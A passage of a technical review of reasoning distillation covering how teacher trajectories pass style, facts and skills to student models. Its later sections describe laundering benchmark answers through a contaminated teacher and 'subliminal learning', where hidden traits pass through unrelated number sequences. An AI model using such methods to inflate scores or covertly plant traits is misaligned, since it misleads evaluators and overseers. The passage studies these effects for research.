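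Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 for students trained on R1's text and at about 0.6 for those trained on gpt-oss's, but a low loss did not mean good teaching. Much of R1's text consists of routine tokens that any student can predict, and these lower the average loss.

Li and colleagues had another model label each reasoning step to see how the two teachers reason. R1 proposed a new idea in 33.3% of its steps and gpt-oss in 22.5%, while gpt-oss spent more of its steps on deduction. R1 followed one new idea immediately with another new idea 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students reproduced their teacher's pattern and sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored.

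Two experiments support this explanation. Deleting a random 10% of the steps harmed the gpt-oss trajectories more than R1's, which suggests that more of R1's steps were dispensable. When Li and colleagues kept only the half of R1's trajectories with the smallest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. Dropping the longest 20% of trajectories instead lowered it to 54.5%, so length itself was not the problem. Some students did lose points because they ran out of tokens, though. Tripling the limit to 96,000 tokens raised the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 54.9%, but it still trailed the gpt-oss version.

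Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B appear in both studies, so the choice of student doesn't explain why the results disagree. The amount of data might explain it. With 5,000 examples, a student may spend most of its training adapting to gpt-oss's unfamiliar style, whereas 500,000 examples may provide enough training to benefit from the more direct reasoning. Nobody has tested this by varying only the number of examples.

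### Can the student finish the solution?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, test a trajectory's suitability by giving the student part of it. They reveal the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and have the student complete it K = 4 times from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of correct completions:

$$R = \frac{1}{3K} \sum_{f} \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_{f,k}$$

Here f is the fraction revealed, and V is 1 if the k-th completion reaches the right answer and 0 if not. A student that succeeds 2, 3 and 4 times out of 4 at the three points has a recovery of 9/12, or 75%.

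On the same 1,000 trajectories, average recovery was 71.0% for a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% with 1.7 billion and 91.9% with 4 billion. Half of the trajectories were hard for the smallest student, which recovered 48.0% of the time on these and 94.0% on the rest, a gap of 46.0 points. For the largest student, the gap was 14.4 points.

Recovery measures more than the fit between a student and a solution. A student that can solve the problem unaided will also finish most partial solutions, and the three fractions don't include 0%, which would show how often students succeed without help. The revealed text also supplies facts. If a student fails after seeing the first quarter of the calcium carbonate solution but succeeds once it has seen the molar masses, it may have lacked only those two numbers.

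### Trajectories with two authors

One way to reduce the mismatch is to have the student write part of its own training text. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, propose a method called TESSY, in which the student supplies the connecting phrases and the teacher supplies the content:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, typically starting with something like "Okay, let's see".
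2. A small model trained for the purpose finds the first token that belongs to the solution itself and deletes everything from there on.
3. The teacher continues from that point, also for up to 20 tokens. A second small model cuts its text at the first token that is only a matter of style.
4. The two models alternate until the reasoning is finished, and the student writes the final answer.
5. The student then trains on the combined text with ordinary SFT.

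In the calcium carbonate trajectory, TESSY would have the student write "Let me check that" and the teacher write the reaction, the molar masses and the arithmetic, so the trajectory would keep the teacher's facts without its style.

Huang and colleagues tested it on programming, with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and Qwen3-8B, which was already a reasoning model, as the student.

| Benchmark | Before training | Teacher's text only | TESSY |
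|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-V5 | 55.1% | 41.3% | 62.9% |
| LiveCodeBench-V6 | 49.6% | 36.6% | 55.4% |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro | 25.4% | 22.1% | 36.7% |
| OJBench | 18.8% | 8.7% | 25.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60.2% | 55.8% | 59.3% |

The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens in the TESSY data, so changing a fairly small part of the text turned a large loss into a gain. The benefit depends on how different the teacher and student are. TESSY beat teacher-only text by 16.8 points with gpt-oss as the teacher, but by only 1.1 points with a larger Qwen3 model. The student's existing way of reasoning also matters, because the base version of Qwen3-8B improved even with the teacher's text alone.

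Style may not be the whole explanation. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the solutions TESSY generated for OJBench problems were 11 points more accurate than gpt-oss's, apparently because the student's phrases led the teacher to finish sooner. Huang and colleagues did not filter out wrong answers, so the TESSY data may also have contained more complete and correct solutions.

### On-policy distillation

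On-policy distillation goes further and has the student write everything. The recipe in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, has four steps:

1. The student writes a trajectory for a question.
2. The software records the probability that the student gave each token.
3. The teacher processes the same text once, without writing anything, and the software records its probability for each token.
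4. Each token's penalty is the log of the student's probability minus the log of the teacher's. Training makes tokens with a high penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely.

Averaged over the tokens the student might write at a given position, this penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

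Here π_θ(v) and π_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v after the student's text so far. The loss adds this up over all positions in the text.

Suppose the student writes that the molar mass of carbon dioxide is 46, giving that token a probability of 0.90, and the teacher gives it 0.001. The penalty is log(0.90/0.001), or 6.8. The student then multiplies by 0.1 and answers 4.6 g. That answer is wrong but follows from the text before it, so the teacher also gives it a high probability and the penalty is close to zero. Thinking Machines Lab shows a real example in which the penalties fall on the phrases that led to the student's mistake and not on its final answer. RLVR, by contrast, gives the whole attempt a single reward.

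On-policy distillation therefore needs relatively little compute. According to Qwen team figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes, reinforcement learning took an 8-billion-parameter student from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation took the same student to 74.4% in 1,800. The 1,800 GPU-hours presumably exclude the compute used to create the teacher. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to go from 60% to 70%, and estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The upper estimate includes the compute the teacher would need to write the extra data, and both are extrapolated from the SFT results.

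Thinking Machines Lab planned to use Qwen3-32B as the teacher but got slightly better results from Qwen3-8B. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a slightly stronger teacher made the student worse. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. After distillation, the student fell to about its level before the reinforcement learning. Using its own earlier version as the teacher had almost the same effect.

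Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must have something new to offer. They call this "new knowledge", but in their experiments it means abilities that the teacher gained through reinforcement learning, not facts. They recommend a first round of SFT on the teacher's text when the two models differ too much.

### Do facts still get through?

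A student that trains only on its own text never sees the teacher's text, so it would probably learn fewer of the teacher's facts. As with RLVR, training can't reward a "44" that the student never writes. But many versions of this method compare the student's and teacher's full probability distributions at each position, and the teacher's distribution contains the "44". Two papers from late 2026 tested whether such facts transfer.

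Tang and Yang generated random tables that map each pair of digits to another digit, so a student could not know or work out the entries without being taught them. The student learned 20 tables and how to apply them in a simple chain. One teacher had also learned five extra tables, and another could combine the original tables in branching calculations. After on-policy distillation, students from four base models averaged 79.1% on new kinds of branching calculation, compared with 0.7% in a control group whose teacher had no extra knowledge or skill. On the five extra tables, students averaged only 13.1%.

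The main cause was the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, as SFT on the teacher's text does in effect. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL but kept training on text the student wrote, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. Using the teacher's text instead made almost no further difference.

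Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, explain why with the gradient of reverse KL on the student's raw score for a token a:

$$\pi_\theta(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)} - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)\right]$$

With reverse KL, the student's probability for a token multiplies the whole gradient for that token's logit. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives "44" a probability of 0.0001 while the teacher gives it 0.90. The gradient for "44" then has a size of about 0.00114. With forward KL, its size is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.90, which is nearly 800 times as large.

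Whether a student trains on its own text or on the correct text matters more when a fact is long. Cho and colleagues trained students to recall random codes. If the code is ABCD and a student writing its own text starts with X, every later correction applies to text that begins with X, so the student can't practise B until it has learned A. Even with forward KL, students that wrote their own text failed on many codes longer than a few dozen tokens, while students trained on the correct text still learned them.

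The phrase "Not new knowledge" in the title of Tang and Yang's paper is too strong. Each of their answers has four digits, and any wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If digit errors are independent, Qwen3-4B's score of 11.0% means it got about 58% of the digits right, compared with 10% by guessing. Cho and colleagues also found that on-policy distillation passed on facts from real documents, though less efficiently. On questions about research papers, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.148 to 0.390 with reverse KL on its own text and to 0.442 with forward KL on the teacher's text. With the paper in its prompt, it scored 0.764. Some of these gains may come from learning the expected form of an answer.

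Tang and Yang's test with real facts is less informative than their test with tables. The student's accuracy on 809 facts from 2026 fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after reverse-KL distillation, although its teacher answered 84.6% correctly. They did not report results for forward KL on the same questions, so it is unclear how many of these facts the student could have learned by another method.

Reverse KL on the student's own text therefore transfers far fewer facts than SFT does, but it still transfers some. Developers often use both methods. Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics student, for example, was trained on 400,000 of QwQ-32B's trajectories before on-policy distillation began, and could have learned facts from them.

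Another Thinking Machines Lab experiment shows that a student's knowledge score can rise even when the teacher lacks the relevant facts. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but made it worse at following instructions. To restore that ability, the lab then trained the model by on-policy distillation on general chat questions, using as the teacher the original Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on the documents. The student's instruction-following recovered, and its score on the company questions rose further, to 41%.

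## How facts in a trajectory reach the student's weights

Most students still train on the teacher's own text. Whether a student retains a fact from that text depends on how unexpected the fact was, how often it recurs and how much its wording varies. Learning the fact can also make the student worse at recalling facts it had already learned.

### The push on an unknown fact

Suppose the teacher's calcium carbonate trajectory gives the molar mass of carbon dioxide as 44 g/mol, and the student gave "44" a probability of only 0.01. SFT then pushes up the token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p = 0.99, about ten times the push on a familiar word with a probability of 0.90. A token can be improbable because it carries new information, because it is wrong, or because the student would have chosen a different but equally good word. SFT pushes just as hard in all three cases, which Li, He and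 colleagues (2026) point out as a drawback in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*.

Even a strong push may not fix the fact in one update, because the probability has a long way to go. To lift "44" from 0.01 to 0.90 while the other tokens' scores stay the same, its raw score has to rise by

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 6.8$$

A rise of 1 would take the probability only to about 0.027. Developers keep each update small so that training stays stable, and each update also combines the gradients from thousands of other tokens. The loss also raises the probability of "44" only in the context of this trajectory. A student could learn to complete the teacher's sentence and still fail to give the same molar mass when the question is worded differently.

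### Repetition and rewording

Just memorising a sentence takes few exposures. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), most models recalled ordinary sentences almost perfectly after three exposures. DeepSeek's students made two or three passes over their training data, so even a fact found in only one trajectory came up two or three times.

Using a fact is harder than reciting it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two fixed formats or by using 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. They graded answers to new questions strictly, for the requested conclusion, and leniently,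 for any answer that contained the relevant fact. After repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact without being able to apply it. More repetition did not consistently help. After varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

The difference grew when Qwen3-4B learned twenty facts one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen after learning by repetition, and 46% after learning from varied examples. Switching the later facts from repetition to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing how the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference.

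Teacher trajectories are closer to the varied examples. A dataset with 16 solutions per question, like the final OpenThoughts set, would contain carbon dioxide's molar mass in up to 16 different passages for the calcium carbonate question alone. But distillation teaches its facts together rather than one at a time, so the amount of forgetting could be quite different.

A model may also retain traces of a fact even when it answers questions about it wrongly. In 54 cases where a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact, O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability it still assigned to a plain statement of that fact. A median of 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. A student could therefore retain traces of a teacher's facts that ordinary tests miss, and later training might make them usable again.

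### New facts and false statements

Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling familiar ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an influential early test of this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers to each factual question, labelled the fact unknown if none was correct, and then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

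The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm at first. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. When it trained only on unknown facts and stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably got right before. After 50 passes, this fell to 55.8%. Reasoning distillation uses far fewer passes, but the model can see a fact just as many times if it appears in many trajectories.

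Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with Qwen and Llama models and looked for its cause. When the training data contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It stayed high when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

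A small model may forget old facts when it learns new ones because it runs out of storage capacity. Kaplan and colleagues taught a small model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the model learned a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with random codes, although the model learned just as many facts. Interference between similar names explains this better than a lack of capacity. However, each fact only links a name to one of a limited number of countries, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model close to its storage limit.

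Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the loss of known facts. When they trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93%. When they penalised the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, it learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on the known ones. They tested these methods on short questions and general instructions, not on long reasoning trajectories.

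*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to reasoning distillation. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and trained a model on facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on short chains of reasoning, such as "Darreus Hsiao's major is Dentistry. Dentistry belongs to Medicine." In some runs, one of the twelve reasoning tasks used only people who were not in the model's earlier training.

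Accuracy on familiar people then fell, most on the task with the new facts, but also on other reasoning tasks and on plain factual questions. The size of the drop depended heavily on how the task was worded. It averaged 25.6% on the original task, 16.6% on tasks that used similar words for a different purpose, and 6.7% on tasks that asked for the same thing in different words. Ending the training with some familiar facts reversed much of the drop. Most of these results are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the researchers checked the main ones on models with up to 32 billion.

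A model can also apply a new fact where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, and the model then described polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Across 1,320 passages, the spillover was greater when the model had assigned the key word a lower probability before training. It appeared mainly for words with a probability below 0.001, and three exposures were enough to produce this pattern. A "44" with a probability of 0.01 is above that threshold, so it should cause little spillover.

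Sun and colleagues rewrote passages so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word. This reduced the spillover by a median of 50% to 75%, depending on the model, and the models still learned the original passages. A good trajectory may have a similar effect. If the teacher first writes that carbon is 12 and each oxygen is 16, the "44" that follows is much less surprising.

The hardest case is a student that is confident in a different answer, such as one that gives "46" a probability of 0.98. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls tokens like the teacher's "44" confident conflicts, and nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks by leaving the most extreme ones out of the loss. This protects the student's knowledge when the student is right and the teacher wrong, but here it would preserve the student's mistake. A related method, *InfoSFT* (2026), gives the most weight to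 tokens of intermediate probability, to balance learning new material with keeping old abilities. Neither method can determine from the probabilities alone whether the teacher's fact is true.

### Measuring facts and reasoning separately

All these experiments used facts that the researchers had chosen or invented. In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025), Wu and colleagues instead tried to measure the facts and the reasoning in a model's ordinary medical answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into t steps, and the researchers calculate two scores. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that are factually correct:

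$$\text{KI} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i$$

For each step, GPT-4o turns the medical claim into a query, retrieves a passage from medical textbooks and judges whether the passage agrees with the claim. If it does, c_i is 1; otherwise c_i is 0. An answer with one false claim in five steps scores 80%.

The second score, Information Gain, measures how much each step helps a model predict the correct answer. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B reads the question and the first i steps, and P_i is the probability it then gives to the correct answer, which has N tokens. The researchers convert this to perplexity, which is lower when the answer is easier to predict, and average the reductions:

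$$\text{PPL}_i = P_i^{-1/N}, \qquad \Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i\right)$$

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 medical questions, using either SFT on trajectories or reinforcement learning without them. The results on medical benchmarks were:

| Training | Knowledge Index | Information Gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 |
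| SFT | 63.4 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 |

They conclude that SFT adds knowledge at the expense of reasoning, while reinforcement learning improves both.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. Its introduction gives the average rise in the Knowledge Index as 6.2% for SFT and 12.4 points for reinforcement learning, but the scores above give 13.7 and 10.5 points. The main results table confirms the SFT score of 63.4. The Information Gain of 0.22 matches the average of only three of the table's five medical benchmarks. The average across all five is 2.35, and nearly four-fifths of that comes from MedMCQA, where the scores are much higher. The text also gives SFT and reinforcement learning the same accuracy, 49.8%, while stating that SFT leads by 4.6 points.

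The fall in Information Gain is weak evidence of worse reasoning. In the sum, every perplexity except the first and last cancels out, which leaves

$$\Delta I = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

If a four-step solution to the calcium carbonate question lowers the perplexity of "4.4 g" from 9 to 1, its score is 2. Adding four correct checking steps that leave the perplexity unchanged lowers the score to 1, even though the solution is just as sound. Wu and colleagues report that SFT adds redundant steps. If the total reduction stayed the same, answers with about 1.8 times as many steps would explain the whole fall from 0.39 to 0.22 without any decline in the student's reasoning.

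Another weakness of the Knowledge Index is that it measures how often a model's claims are correct, not how many facts the model knows. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers and gave it no medical text to copy, yet it raised the index about three-quarters as much as SFT did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to avoid reasoning that contains false claims. Some of the 13.7-point rise after SFT could have the same cause, so the whole rise cannot be assumed to come from imported facts.

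Using GPT-4o as the judge may also favour the SFT student. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the medical trajectories in this dataset came from GPT-4o. The student had therefore learned to write like its judge. The textbook passages limit this bias but may not remove it.

The paper also concludes that the general reasoning ability of DeepSeek's distilled models transfers poorly to medicine. After the same medical SFT, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model averaged 38.1% on the five benchmarks, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. But DeepSeek built its model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, so the distilled model may have scored lower because it had less medical knowledge before it was trained on any reasoning trajectories.

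### Sorting the questions

Thapa and colleagues took a simpler approach and sorted the test questions instead of the steps in the answers. They trained a small classifier on questions that experts had labelled as mainly testing knowledge or mainly testing reasoning, then applied it to 11 biomedical benchmarks. It classified only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. A higher score on these benchmarks could therefore come largely from better recall.

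In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three medical datasets, each with and without its reasoning trajectories. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the trajectories in one dataset, m23k, and GPT-4o wrote those in the other two.

| Training or prompting | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| No training, direct answer | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| No training, told to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% |
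| medical-o1, answers only | 55.1% | 41.7% |
| medical-o1, with trajectories | 56.6% | 42.1% |
| MedReason, answers only | 55.1% | 44.4% |
| MedReason, with trajectories | 54.9% | 41.2% |
| m23k, answers only | 52.5% | 38.3% |
| m23k, with trajectories | 60.5% | 47.1% |

Only the m23k trajectories gave a clear advantage over training on answers alone. They raised reasoning-heavy scores by 8.8 points (9.5 in the paper's text) and knowledge-heavy scores by 8.0. Telling the untrained model to reason step by step raised its knowledge-heavy score by 8.5 points without giving it any new facts, presumably because the written steps helped it recall facts or rule out wrong options. The m23k student's knowledge-heavy gain may therefore not come from facts in R1's text. The student scored 3.6 points higher than the prompted model on knowledge-heavy questions and 6.4 points higher on reasoning-heavy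 ones.

Results from reinforcement learning also count against the idea that SFT mainly supplies facts and reinforcement learning mainly improves reasoning. Thapa and colleagues trained the m23k student with reinforcement learning on 7,627 difficult questions that the classifier had marked as reasoning-heavy. Its knowledge-heavy score rose by 3.1 points, to 63.6%, and its reasoning-heavy score by 1.9 points. When they instead added R1's trajectories for the same questions to the SFT data, the knowledge-heavy score stayed at 60.5% and the reasoning-heavy score rose by 2.0 points.

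The labels are rough. The classifier agreed with the expert labels on 81% of test questions, about as often as a medical expert who labelled them independently. A model that used only word count reached 72%, because reasoning-heavy questions tend to be long case descriptions. Many of these questions also require factual knowledge. In one, a mechanic who has been repairing a tractor is short of breath, with narrowed pupils and wheezing. Choosing the right treatment requires knowing the signs of pesticide poisoning.

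### Can reinforcement learning find the facts?

*DeReason* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same science and general problems. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and an instruction-trained Qwen3 model of the same size wrote the solutions for SFT.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 26.5% | 25.4% | 8.1% |
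| Reinforcement learning only | 62.8% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 12.2% |
| SFT only | 68.6% | 46.8% | 38.4% | 13.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on random problems | 68.6% | 47.8% | 39.4% | 15.8% |
| SFT on easier problems, then reinforcement learning on hard ones | 68.4% | 50.0% | 40.2% | 16.7% |

The first three benchmarks cover many academic subjects, while BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Hu and colleagues argue that SFT does better because science requires formulas and other domain knowledge that a model can hardly discover by trial and error. Their method, *DeReason*, uses a language model to rate how much reasoning each problem needs. It then applies SFT to the easier problems, which span many subjects, and reinforcement learning to the hardest, which are mostly mathematics. Adding reinforcement learning raised the BBEH score by 3.2 points but did not improve the MMLU-Pro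 score, which is consistent with the two methods teaching different things.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether missing facts caused the gap, and their results give some reason to doubt it. On this dataset, SFT led reinforcement learning by about 6 points on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA but only about 2 on three mathematics benchmarks, which fits their explanation. But on a second dataset, SFT led by 5 to 9 points in mathematics, at least as much as on the science tests. The teacher was also the same size as the student and from the same family, so it may not have known many more facts. It had been trained much more in how to solve problems, and the student could have learned those skills from its solutions.

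### When the user wants the facts

For many users, a teacher's facts are a benefit, as Hsieh and colleagues argued in 2023. A hospital that wants a small model to answer clinical questions needs it to know which drugs damage hearing, and it matters little to the hospital whether a higher score comes from that knowledge or from better reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that medical knowledge was more closely related to accuracy than Information Gain was on four of their five medical benchmarks. Imported facts are a problem mainly for a researcher who reads the higher score as evidence of better reasoning, or for a developer who expects the improvement to carry over to another subject. (Memorised test answers are an exception, since they help nobody.)

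The benefit of learning facts from trajectories depends on those facts being true and on the student retaining what it already knew. Looking information up when needed avoids some of that risk. Thapa and colleagues tried this without training Llama on the trajectories, instead adding the two most similar training examples, with their trajectories, to each prompt. With medical-o1, overall accuracy was 51.1%, close to the 51.9% from training on the trajectories. With MedReason, retrieval did better than training, at 52.8% against 50.4%. Training had a clear lead only with m23k, which has the longest trajectories, at 56.1% against 51.7%.

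## How benchmark answers leak through a teacher

A teacher model can learn the answers to published benchmarks from web text or from researchers' prompts. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) cites a review in which about 42% of the papers examined had exposed benchmark data to models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a student trains on such a teacher's solutions to other questions, the student's benchmark score may rise even though its training data contains no benchmark questions. Anyone who inspected only that data could mistake the rise for better reasoning.

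### A teacher trained on the test

Mansurov and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, in three stages that they named after the stages of money laundering:

1. Placement: they trained a teacher on the questions and answers in GPQA Diamond until it got at least 93% of them right.
2. Layering: they trained a student to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated questions, either from medical exams (MedMCQA) or from reading-comprehension tests (RACE).
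3. Integration: they tested the student on GPQA Diamond.

The loss in the second stage was

$$L_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{soft}}$$

L_hard is the ordinary loss on the correct answers to the medical or reading questions. L_soft measures how much the student's scores for the answer options differ from the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two losses.

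| Student | Teacher | GPQA after medical questions | GPQA after reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.9% | 69.2% |
| BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 69.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.4% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 30.4% |

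BERT is a small language model from 2018. With ordinary training on the same questions, the two-layer version scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. After distillation, it scored close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models. The Llama students scored far lower, at 30% to 39%. The paper gives no score for a Llama student with an uncontaminated teacher, so it is unclear how much of their score came from the leak.

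The leak depended little on the medical content. When Mansurov and colleagues replaced every answer option with random characters, the two-layer BERT still reached 56.6% on GPQA, and with four identical options it reached 50.0%. Training on only 500 medical questions still gave 49.0%. Memorising GPQA probably changed the teacher's scores on all kinds of questions, so a student that closely reproduces those scores ends up with similar weights, including the changes that hold the GPQA answers. The effect disappeared when α was set to 0, which made the student ignore the teacher's scores.

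These students chose among options and trained on the teacher's numerical scores, as in older soft-label distillation, and never read a written solution. *Training on the Test Model*, a 2024 paper on search ranking, found a similar leak, but its students also trained on the teacher's output distribution. Most reasoning distillation uses only text, so neither experiment shows that test answers would leak through trajectories.

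### Leaks through text alone

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested text directly in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained one Qwen and one Gemma teacher on a larger GPQA set that includes the Diamond questions. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 answers to general questions and 3,000 sequences of numbers, and students trained with ordinary SFT on either the answers or the number sequences.

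| Student | Before training | Number sequences | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 29.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 25.3% | 29.3% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-4B | 29.3% | 31.3% | 35.9% |

The average gains were 3.2 points from numbers and 4.8 from general answers. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Most of these results also come from one training run each. All eight scores rose, which makes chance less likely, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the students in each family had not shared a teacher.

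Some of the rise may also come from the extra training. For Qwen3-0.6B, Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that had not trained on GPQA. Training on the contaminated teacher's general answers gave a score 5.1 points higher than training on the clean teacher's, a difference of ten questions. For number sequences, the difference was three questions. This is moderate evidence of a leak through general answers and weak evidence of one through number sequences.

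Results for the same student were clearer on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It scored 57.3% after training on general answers from a teacher trained on ARC, and 49.2% after training on a clean teacher's answers. The ARC-trained teacher had seen only ARC's training questions, so the student gained skill at the task rather than leaked test answers. Neither experiment used long reasoning trajectories, which give a teacher many more chances to reproduce something it has memorised.

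### Subliminal learning

Text about one subject can affect a student's behaviour on another. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any output that contains anything else.
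3. A student trains on the numbers without seeing the prompt about cats.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the related explanation that a student that learns to predict the altered number sequences also learns the steering vector that altered them. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations.

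This works best when teacher and student come from the same base model, presumably because the same internal change has the same meaning in both. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites one exception, in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA. It depended on the prompt, too. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% with an empty prompt. The untrained model did so in 8.9%.

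*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher can pass on skills, which are more complex than animal preferences. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training a student from the same base model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. When training changed only the weights added to both models' attention layers, the student reached 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%, and a student from a different base model barely improved.

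The student could already count letters to some extent. To test a skill that it lacked entirely, Dubiński and colleagues had models predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the outputs that a model's predictions explain. The teacher reached 0.92, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text reached 0.38. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but its R² was 0.00.

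A fact such as the molar mass of carbon dioxide is more like the random network than like a fondness for cats, because a student that doesn't know it has nothing to strengthen. These results give little reason to think that many new facts pass through text that never states them. Facts the student already partly knows might still pass through, as might general habits such as a way of choosing between options.

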